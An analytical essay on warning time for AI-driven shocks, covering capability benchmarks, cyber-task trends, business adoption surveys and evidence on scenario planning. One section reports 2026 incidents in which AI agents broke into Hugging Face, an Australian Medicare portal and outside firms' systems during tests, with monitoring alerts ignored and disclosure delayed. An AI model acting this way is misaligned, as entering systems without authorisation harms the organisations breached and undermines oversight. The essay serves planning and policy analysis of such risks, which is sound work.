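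This should reassure planners more about some dangers than others. A company can't replace an accountant with a system that fails one task in five, so plans for job losses should give a lot of weight to evidence from real work. Criminals need much less reliability. If a model finds a way into a hospital's network in only 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, thirty attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9³⁰). A computer can also usually check whether an attack has worked, as in METR's tasks. METR's 50% threshold may therefore be too strict for the hospital group, even though it is far too generous for a plan about jobs.

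### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

Epoch AI's index combines results from many tests into one score, which has risen fairly steadily. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch's estimate of the rise as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4, which fits METR's recent figures well. Someone following only this index would have seen a year of rapid but unsurprising progress.

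A broad index can hide a jump in one skill. Suppose an index is the average of 50 tests. In one quarter, 49 of them rise by 2 points and the hacking test rises by 30. The index goes up by 2.6 points instead of 2, a difference most people would take for noise.

Something like this happened with cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, estimated that the length of hacking and other cyber tasks AI could complete doubled roughly every eight months. The best models had gone from tasks of less than ten minutes in early 2023 to tasks of over an hour by mid-2025. The institute later estimated a faster trend, and then newer models exceeded that one as well, according to its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

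These revisions make a large difference to warning time. Going from one hour to 16 hours takes four doublings. A planner in mid-2025 who assumed eight months per doubling would have expected AI to manage 16-hour cyber tasks in early 2028. At four months per doubling, the expected date moves up to late 2026. The institute described eight months as an upper bound, but a planner could easily have copied the number without that qualification.

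Jumps are more likely in some fields than in others. Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration in three of the measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. AI companies have worked hard on these two fields, and answers in them are easy to check automatically, so companies can train models on huge numbers of attempts. It is also easy to check automatically whether a model has found a software flaw, which gives the hospital group another reason to follow cyber tests rather than a general index.

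The most dramatic recent jump was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of about 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September. But Astra scored 99.9% on the same day when run with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. Designers of new tests also tend to choose problems that existing models can't solve, so scores start near zero and have a lot of room to rise. The formula doesn't work here because a percentage can't keep doubling.

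It is therefore hard to say how large an advance a given jump in a score represents. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where one more unit always means the same increase in heat. A small rise in a score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the other way round. Fithian's finding about tasks between 2 and 30 minutes suggests that METR's scale has this problem too.

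Researchers had a similar argument about earlier language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described "emergent abilities", which small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. The following year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly.

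That dispute is now mostly of historical interest, but the choice of score still affects how much warning people get. Suppose an attack has 15 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the whole attack in 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 46%. Counting completed steps shows steady progress well before the sudden jump in completed attacks. The damage to a hospital, for example, would still come suddenly, because it results from completed attacks.

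### How forecasters misjudged the pace

Even people who follow these trends closely have underestimated them. On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR measured would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 hours as her 80th. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative", although she didn't take the exact figure literally. If Astra's work week means 40 hours, the result reached her 80th percentile months before the end of the year.

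Cotra used the trend in time horizons but gave most weight to the long-run trend since 2019. Extrapolated from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, that trend gives a time horizon of about 22 hours at the end of 2026. The trend since 2023 gives 45 hours, and the trend since 2024 gives 122. She raised her estimate a little because she knew that progress might have accelerated. With hindsight, she should have raised it more, but this was much less obvious when she made the forecast, two weeks before METR published its new figures.

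Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, by its authors' own grading, and Naam thinks the original scenario overestimated the length of real-world tasks AI can do by a factor of more than a hundred. Forecasts have been too low mostly for test results and too high mostly for what AI could do in practice.

More recently, the doubling time itself seems to have shortened unexpectedly. METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though they were very unsure of that number.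 Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

If progress keeps accelerating, the formula overestimates the warning time, because it assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Four doublings at four months each would give 16 months of warning. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, the total falls to less than 13 months (4 + 3.4 + 2.9 + 2.5). The overestimate grows with the number of doublings left before the threshold.

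There are good reasons to be cautious about the 1.9 figure. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic accelerated partly by catching up with competitors, and he cites two economists who think higher research spending explains much of the acceleration. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

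It also matters to planners whether the data show a single jump or a lasting change of pace, because a single jump brings every later date forward by the same amount, while a lasting acceleration shortens every future warning. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit one step up at Mythos Preview with progress otherwise continuing as before, but he thinks the data on Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits it quite well.

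### What outsiders see, and when

Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The company said the details could help competitors speed up their research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that organisations such as METR get access only when a company's policies allow it. The public estimate was a speed-up of 1.7 before METR's report, and it rose to 1.9 only because METR could count models Anthropic hadn't released.

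METR's public figures also come with a delay, because it publishes a time horizon only after the model is public, and the evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for 73 days by the time METR listed the model. METR also doesn't have the capacity to test every model. After it added Mythos Preview, its tracker still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

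Time horizons are also hard to measure for models that succeed at nearly every task in the test. To find a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finds the length at which the rate reaches 50%. For the strongest models, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, where there are hardly any data. METR therefore warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

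METR updated its tasks on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). For the 196 days before that, planners had no reliable measurement of time horizons above 16 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the time horizon would have tripled in that period. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so longer tasks probably won't solve the measurement problem permanently.

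Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. They recommend tracking several imperfect signals in real time and looking for breaks in trends as well as extrapolating them. This approach would have helped in spring 2026, when the time-horizon measure had reached its ceiling but the cyber tests still showed something unusual. It wouldn't have revealed an unreleased model that only its developer could test.

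From METR's new figures on 29 January, the hospital group would have expected a 16-hour model on 14 April, only a week after Mythos Preview was actually announced on 7 April. But the forecast would have come 68 days before the announcement, and the group needed 100 days' warning.

The group would have had enough time only if it had used an older, less reliable estimate. METR added GPT-5 to its tracker on 6 August 2025, with a time horizon of 138 minutes under the method it used then. From there, the formula gives a date of early June 2026 for a 16-hour model if the doubling time is 109 days, and February 2027 if it is the long-run 196 days. The group would have had eight months to prepare, which is more than enough, but the predicted dates would have been two and ten months too late.

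## How much warning is there of a deployment shock?

The amount of warning depends on how the shock comes about. Firms may adopt AI gradually until enough of them use it to disrupt a labour market, and official surveys track this adoption fairly closely. A capability that one company controls may spread to anyone with the right hardware, which has recently taken several months. A product release or an accident may also cause a shock overnight. In several cases in 2026, AI agents got into real systems without authorisation, and most outsiders heard about it months later. Test scores don't show when a shock will happen, because they don't determine when a company will release a model or when a hospital will let an AI agent edit patient records.

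### Counting the firms that use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau publishes survey results on whether businesses used AI in the past fortnight and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of current users between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. The bureau had published this analysis by 22 May, less than three weeks after the last answers came in.

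The question about plans is more useful as a warning, because the people who answer it will make the decision. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with this. A year later, firms may have been too optimistic. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that adoption would reach 22% within six months if firms did what they expected. On 3 May the rate was 19.8%. That is less than half of the expected rise, although some firms still had almost three months to go.

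Neither question measures how much firms use AI or how much freedom they give it. A hospital that drafts letters with a chatbot and a hospital that lets agents change patient records would both answer yes. The bureau does ask about AI in 15 separate business functions, but it takes longer to publish those answers. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), it collected them from 17 November to 8 February and published them on 7 May, when the earliest were almost six months old.

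The wording of the main question also changed in November 2025, from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. A department that had set a trigger based on the old figures could have seen it go off just because the new question was broader.

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with the method of counting. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites another survey in which about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. These figures are compatible, since an employee can use a chatbot in a firm that doesn't consider itself an AI user. For a plan about jobs, the 32% is probably a better guide than the 18%, but it still includes firms that use AI very little.

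Employment data lag surveys of AI use because they change only after firms change whom they hire. In an August update to Stanford's "Canaries" study of young workers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A gap this large should be taken seriously even before general unemployment rises.

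It is harder to tell which scenario the gap points to. In Slow Burn, the Government Office for Science's UK scenario with the lowest labour displacement, job losses are confined to the most junior and routine roles, or firms hire fewer people. That looks rather like the Stanford result. But the much more disruptive Transformation Economy could easily begin the same way, since a firm can stop hiring juniors long before it dismisses experienced staff. To distinguish the two, a labour ministry would need to watch whether the gap spreads to older workers.

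### What the average can hide

A national average can rise slowly while one industry changes fast. Suppose an industry contains 2% of all firms, and the share of them using AI jumps from 20% to 80% in three months. The national rate would rise by only 1.2 percentage points (0.02 × 60). The actual national rate varied within a three-point range between December and May, so someone watching only that rate would not notice the jump.

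Sector figures help with this. In early May, AI use was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Use had risen since December among firms with at least 20 employees but not significantly among smaller ones. A planner who follows these breakdowns would notice the hypothetical industry above if the table listed it separately.

Even a detailed breakdown would miss a change at one important supplier. If the hospital group's records supplier gives its AI agents more freedom, every hospital that uses it faces a deployment shock, but the survey counts the supplier as a single firm whose answer is still yes. The group would learn more by asking the supplier directly.

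### Does adoption follow capability?

If adoption followed capability, planners could use trends in test scores to predict both. The UK scenarios mostly assume that it does, because reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. But besides the legal and cultural barriers mentioned earlier, the Government Office for Science warns that a shortage of computing power or energy could limit widespread use, and that public trust could be one of the most important factors.

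The winter of 2025–26 is a rough test. On METR's measure, the time horizon of Anthropic's best public model roughly doubled between November and February, from about 5 hours to about 12. Between December and May, the share of American firms using AI rose by at most three percentage points, and the Census Bureau found no significant change in information or finance, where use was already high.

This comparison somewhat understates the link between capability and adoption. The survey counts only whether a firm uses AI, so it misses heavier use by existing users, and half a year is a short time to buy software and retrain staff. Adoption had also been growing faster before, as Allen reports that it rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, under the old question. Capability and adoption may well move together over several years, but a planner who saw test scores double in February would have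 learned very little about how many firms would use AI in May.

The differences between firms are better evidence. Any business can buy access to much the same models, yet 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. Capability may explain some of the gap between information firms and shops, since AI is better at writing code than at stacking shelves, but it can't easily explain the gap between large and small firms. Large firms are more likely to have someone whose job is to find uses for AI and someone else who can check the legal risks.

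Adoption can also jump without a large advance in capability, as it did with ChatGPT. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues that existing AI systems could transform labour markets if organisations deployed them widely. It adds that politicians tend to underestimate public resistance, and that public fascination could quickly turn to anxiety, slowing useful applications as well as harmful ones. If so, a very capable system that frightened people could reduce adoption.

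Government response time also matters. According to CFG, the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass. That may be fast enough for gradual adoption across the economy but too slow for a sudden change in one profession. Planners therefore need separate signposts for capability and use, and should expect the two to diverge for a year or more at a time.

### When a closed capability becomes an open one

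The hospital group learned from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview that AI could already find serious software flaws on its own. After that warning, the group only had to estimate when criminals would be able to do the same. One likely way is through an open-weight model that has caught up with Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks is four to seven months. Counted from 7 April 2026, that puts an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November:

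| Time for open-weight models to catch up | Warning | Group with a trigger (100 days) | Group without a trigger (135 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 122 days | 22 days to spare | 13 days late |
| Seven months | 214 days | 114 days to spare | 79 days to spare |

This is about as good as warning gets in AI, because it starts from a dated public event and doesn't depend on extrapolating a trend that may change. It also makes the decision easier, because a sceptical board member can no longer argue that the capability is unrealistic. A closed model showing the capability would be a sensible trigger for any measure that takes about three months.

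The gap is an estimate of what usually happens, but the group has to worry about the earliest plausible date. A developer might train an open-weight model specifically to find software flaws and catch up on that skill well before catching up in general. The threat could also arrive later than the gap suggests, because a model may match Mythos Preview on a test but not in a real attack, and criminals still need suitable hardware and time to learn how to use the model. Both dates have now passed. In November the Bank of England singled out open-weight models as an area of progress, but that doesn't mean one of them has matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws.

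The warning could be shorter if someone stole a leading model, or if a leading company published the parameters of its own best model. Theft would shorten it most, because the thief would need no time to catch up. The Government Office for Science notes that China has become the leader in open-weight systems, so the length of the warning depends partly on what a fairly small number of Chinese companies decide to publish.

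Other developers can also train their own models on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. This is much easier when anyone can buy access. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners therefore probably gave defenders some extra time, and they would lose some of it if a rival sold a similar model to the public. Someone might also make an existing open-weight model more capable by giving it better tools, in which case the hospital group would have no release date to watch for.

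Keeping a new closed model secret shortens the public's warning before open-weight developers match it, even if those developers work no faster. Suppose, for illustration, that they match a closed model six months after its developer finishes it. If the developer announces the model immediately, everyone has six months' notice. If it first spends two months testing the model privately, which is usually sensible, outsiders have only four months' notice.

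### Releases and accidents

A company can release a product with almost no warning. OpenAI's staff had about two weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and the press had a day. But people can arrange in advance to be warned. The hospital group could ask its records supplier to commit by contract to giving 100 days' notice before letting AI agents change live systems.

No contract would have given notice of the 2026 agent incidents, because nobody had decided that the agents should enter the systems involved. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Models from Anthropic and Google got into outside organisations' systems while being tested for hacking skills. Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers, was involved in Google's three incidents and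 in the first three that Anthropic disclosed.

The table compares when these incidents happened with when people found out. The Hugging Face dates come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the Medicare dates come from documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the date of the public announcement comes from 24tv.ua's *AI-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий портал Австралії та отримав доступ до закритих даних* (2026). The dates for the test breaches come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, and Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

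| Incident | When it happened | Developer found out | Affected organisation learned | Public learned | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Peak 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, on its own | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 3–5 days; 8–10 days for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September | 24 September | 97 days |
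| Three test breaches (Anthropic) | Earliest in April | 24 July | Anthropic began notifying on 27 July | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Fourth test breach (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 221–251 days |
| Three test breaches (Google) | May | Late July, from Irregular | By 18 September | 18 September | 110–140 days |

The last column gives a range where only the month of an incident is public. Australian dates can also be a day ahead of American ones. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the Medicare breach to 18 June and counts 84 days until OpenAI told the agency, but the Australian dates in the table give 83.

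Hugging Face is the exception, because it noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had yet disclosed the exact date of the attack.

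An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack peaked, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. Another internal team had noticed related behaviour about a month before the alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Only OpenAI, which ran the agents, had a usable signal, and the company didn't act on it.

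In most of the other cases, the developer and the affected organisations were also unaware of what had happened. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, and had identified all three incidents by the following day. The evidence had been in its records for about three months or more. Anthropic missed a set of test sessions in that first review, which is why the January incident came to light last.

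### What a duty to report would change

AI companies have decided for themselves which of these incidents to make public. Google thought its incidents didn't warrant disclosure because its model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised the mistake. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google disclosed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI also chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it.

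A legal deadline would help in some of these cases. Under a hypothetical rule requiring companies to notify a regulator and the affected organisation within three days of discovering an incident, Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, would have known by 15 August instead of 10 September. A regulator would have known about the Google incidents by early August at the latest, at least six weeks before the public. But the rule would have made no difference to Anthropic's first three incidents or to Hugging Face, because the developers notified everyone they could reach within three days of finding out.

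The companies took longer to discover the incidents than to report them. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened and sent its email 29 days later. For Anthropic's earliest July disclosure, at least 85 of the 88 days passed before the company discovered the incident. A duty to report known incidents wouldn't require companies to look for others, and might even discourage them from looking. It would probably have to come with a duty to monitor agents and to search old records when a competitor reports something similar. Anthropic's review suggests that such a search can produce results within a day or two.

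The rule would also have to cover incidents that cause no damage. Planners can learn as much from a harmless breach as from a harmful one, because it shows what agents can reach when something goes wrong. The FCA followed the same logic when it decided to have British financial firms report significant near misses as well as failures. Google's argument makes some sense if disclosure is meant to help victims rather than planners.

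Companies can send a quick confidential notice and publish an account later, even if they reasonably object that early reports are often wrong and that publishing too early could draw attackers to an unrepaired flaw. OpenAI attributed the 29 days between discovering the Medicare breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Hugging Face went public within days and said it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

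A notice can also go unread for some time after it is sent. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am Australian time to a Services Australia address for security tips from the public. Staff saw it about 36 hours later, and Information Age reports that it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Prime minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the choice of mailbox. His government has set up a taskforce that will consider, among other things, whether existing law is adequate, and the government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

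If Anthropic had found and published its January incident by the end of February, the hospital group would have had 133 days before the attack on Hugging Face peaked, more than the 100 it needs to speed up its patching. A single breach during a test might not have convinced the board to spend much money, but it would have justified checking which of the hospitals' own systems an agent could reach from the internet.

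## Do scenarios written in advance work better than scenarios written afterwards?

A warning helps the hospital group only if its managers change their plans, and scenarios are supposed to make that easier. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether AI scenarios do this better when planners write them before an event or after it. A direct test would give some organisations scenarios in advance, have others write them after a surprise, and compare how well they coped. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on whether scenarios change people's judgement at all, and from historians and official inquiries that examined what organisations did with their scenarios in a crisis.

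### Do scenarios change people's judgement?

People tend to be too sure of their forecasts. For example, managers asked for a range that will almost certainly contain next year's profit margin usually give one that is too narrow. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker tested whether scenarios reduce this overconfidence. MBA students forecast figures such as profit margins and market shares, and gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. Schoemaker explained that one bias was offsetting another. A detailed story makes an outcome seem more likely than it is, as in the Istanbul experiment about Poland, so people take seriously some outcomes they would otherwise have ignored.

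Schoemaker's study had no control group, so the students may have given wider ranges just because they had thought about the question for longer. Kuhn and Sniezek ran an experiment with a control group in 1996 and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates forecast things like world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than those who hadn't (summarised in Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*). Schoemaker's MBA students knew more about their subjects, which might also explain the difference. But Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that they also failed to reproduce his result in a similar experiment. It now seems rather doubtful that scenarios reliably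 correct overconfidence.

There is better evidence on framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a hospital board might approve a patching policy described as stopping 80% of attacks but reject the same policy described as letting 20% through. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, part of one, or a control group. Scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did.

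Random assignment makes this a stronger test than Schoemaker's. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just spent hours on an exercise may well think it helped. Derbyshire and colleagues also question whether students working on a simplified problem tell us much about executives working on a real one.

Phadnis and colleagues studied a setting closer to real planning. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose roads, railway lines and port facilities for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. A few days beforehand, they said which investments the agency should make and how sure they were. On the morning of the workshop, each group studied one scenario and judged the investments under it. In the afternoon, everybody saw the results for all the scenarios.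 The participants answered the original questions again after each session.

The scenarios led experts at a state transport department to change 55% of their judgements by the end of the day, and experts at a port to change 70%. But average confidence at the port barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%.

Using a single scenario shifted people's judgements towards the investments that suited it. When experts at the port changed their judgement of an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if it suited their scenario, and 69% were against it if it didn't. But some of this shift may just come from people trying to be consistent. The group decided by vote which investments suited the scenario, and an expert who has just used poker chips to vote for a railway line in front of colleagues will probably support it on a questionnaire soon afterwards.

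The experts who were most certain before the workshop changed only about 36% of their judgements after one scenario, roughly half the rate of the others. This is a problem for planners, who most need to persuade people like the board member who is certain that hackers will never target the hospital.

In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing. At first, 65% of their answers favoured the least flexible option, which was to commit to specific projects. After they had seen several scenarios, 50% still did. This shift towards flexibility is useful if nobody knows which future is coming.

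These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. The experts didn't have to answer for their recommendations, and they used the scenarios only once, whereas Shell's managers saw new scenarios year after year.

Two further experiments had clearer measures of success. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool with either scenarios or a forecast. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the full range of uncertainties. In *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), players of a business simulation had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Those who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy,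 and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when a player's old strategy had worked very well.

A hospital group that has never had a serious breach is in a similar position to the experiment's successful players, so a scenario written in advance may do little to change its plans. A visible attack on another hospital might do more. But none of the experiments tested this, because none compared scenarios written before an event with scenarios written after it.

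Reviews of the wider literature are not very encouraging. Derbyshire and colleagues count 23 ways of creating scenarios, few of which have been tested. They don't think any experiment has combined a random sample of the relevant people with random assignment to groups, and concede this may be too much to ask. Frith and Tapinos (2020) find that most publications explain how to do scenario planning and assert that it works, but rarely show how particular steps lead to particular results. The European Environment Agency collected 52 pieces of research evaluating scenario work and still called for a broader evidence base.

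Much of the other evidence consists of success stories. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls these extremely weak scientific evidence because they don't show where the method fails, and it recommends studying failures too. Statistics about companies have a similar weakness. One field study found that firms using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger firms may be more likely to do scenario planning.

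### What Shell foresaw in 1973

Shell is the most famous success story of scenario planning. In the usual version, the company was ready for the 1973 oil shock because Pierre Wack and his team saw it coming. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), historian Jenny Andersson's study of the company's scenario archives, notes considerable hyperbole in the management books and articles that appeared after Wack told the story in the Harvard Business Review in the 1980s.

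The documents from the time are less impressive but still quite good. The dates and prices below come from Jefferson's *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) and Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022). Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974. Turnbull is a historian who used Wack's papers and British government records.

| Date | What Shell's planners did |
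|---|---|
| January 1971 | A planning paper did not consider oil prices above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 |
| June 1971 | Wack presented three scenarios to executives, including a crisis, with little effect |
| September 1972 | Wack warned senior managers of a major break in the oil market, probably around 1975 |
| January 1973 | In the highest-priced of the new scenarios, oil rose to $6.15 |
| May 1973 | A report on a single, extreme scenario urged governments to act |
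| October 1973 | Wack and colleagues visited governments, and the embargo began later that month |

Shell's planners correctly expected oil-producing countries to restrict supply and prices to jump. But they expected this about two years later than it happened, and their highest price, $6.15, was too low. Jefferson says he had privately guessed $10 to $12 and that the actual rise was in line with this. If so, the most pessimistic scenario reached only a little more than half the real price. Jefferson was recalling his guess decades later, but the $6.15 comes from the scenario book.

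The warning to governments also came late. The embargo began five months after the May report and at most weeks after the October visits. Governments had enough time to plan rationing, but far too little to cut oil use in factories and homes. In the terms of the first section, Shell's scenario was good, but its warning time was shorter than the governments' response time.

Historians disagree about how much the scenarios changed Shell. Fosbrook, a historian of scenario planning, doubts that they affected the company's operations. Turnbull agrees with much of this criticism but finds evidence in Wack's papers that his work influenced the company. He also argues that the scenario method affected how Edward Heath's government responded to the crisis, although Wack's own role was indirect.

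Even if Shell did cope well, other oil companies had seen some of the same danger. Andersson mentions a 1967 study in which BP expected the oil-producing countries to constrain supply, and Turnbull reports that other companies also warned governments of shortages. So it is hard to say what Shell gained from scenarios that it wouldn't have gained from following the news.

The clearest case of the scenarios influencing an investment turned out badly. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power supplied much more of the world's energy. Jefferson connects this work to Shell's costly 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a new kind of nuclear reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and its partner bought Shell out in 1981. So the executives did act on a scenario, but they seem to have treated it as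 a forecast.

Jefferson also describes a smaller success. In 1975, planners in Shell's chemicals business saw signs of recovery and considered a major expansion. He convinced them that customers were only refilling their inventories, and says the medium-term scenarios helped. This is Jefferson's own account, but using scenarios to question a specific decision is more typical than using them to predict an oil crisis.

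### Flu, hurricanes and terrorism

Emergency planners offer a harder test, because a disaster soon shows whether they prepared for the right thing.

A flu pandemic topped the UK government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. But a coronavirus caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and people could spread it without symptoms. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that British preparations hadn't anticipated this, which made the response ineffective. The plans largely assumed that officials couldn't stop a new flu from spreading and would have to manage its effects, so the country was poorly prepared for mass testing and contact tracing.

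Britain's main failure in preparing for Covid-19 was that its scenario was too narrow, but officials also failed to act on what they had learned. In 2016, British health officials held a small exercise called Alice about an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and discussed quarantine and contact tracing. A much larger flu exercise the same year, Cygnus, showed that the country wasn't ready for a severe pandemic, and the government still hadn't carried out many of the recommendations when Covid-19 arrived. Lack of money was a smaller part of the problem, since the country had spent a good deal on preparing for flu.

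The mistake is understandable, because flu had caused most of the pandemics of the previous century. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) describes an experiment that suggests why planners make it so easily. Participants in a simulated scenario exercise assigned values to extreme outcomes. Their values didn't differ significantly whether they were told to think of "plausible" or "probable" outcomes, but telling a third group to think of "surprising" outcomes did make a difference. Most scenario planners, including the Government Office for Science in its AI scenarios, ask for plausible futures, so they may get a narrower range than they intend.

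In July 2004, federal, state and local officials in Louisiana spent several days working through an imaginary hurricane named Pam, which flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later and killed fewer than 2,000. In the exercise, water flowed over the levees, whereas in Katrina many of the floodwalls broke. But the officials had correctly foreseen that most of the city would be under water, that many residents would be unable to leave, and that rescuers would have to find them shelter and medical care.

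The scenario was good, and a better one would hardly have helped, because the failure came afterwards. The officials left the exercise with unfinished plans, and follow-up work stalled, partly for lack of money. When Katrina struck more than a year later, they still hadn't arranged enough transport for people without cars. The hospital group could easily fail in the same way if it held an exercise on AI-enabled attacks and then put off paying for the backup system that the exercise showed it needed.

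Planners may be able to find out in advance how willing an organisation is to act on a scenario. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and argues that interviewing participants beforehand can help show this. Warning signs include managers who defend a failing strategy, put off a difficult choice or pass responsibility to somebody else. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the interviews cost little. If every manager at the hospital group says that the software supplier is responsible for security, another scenario probably won't change much until the board decides who is responsible.

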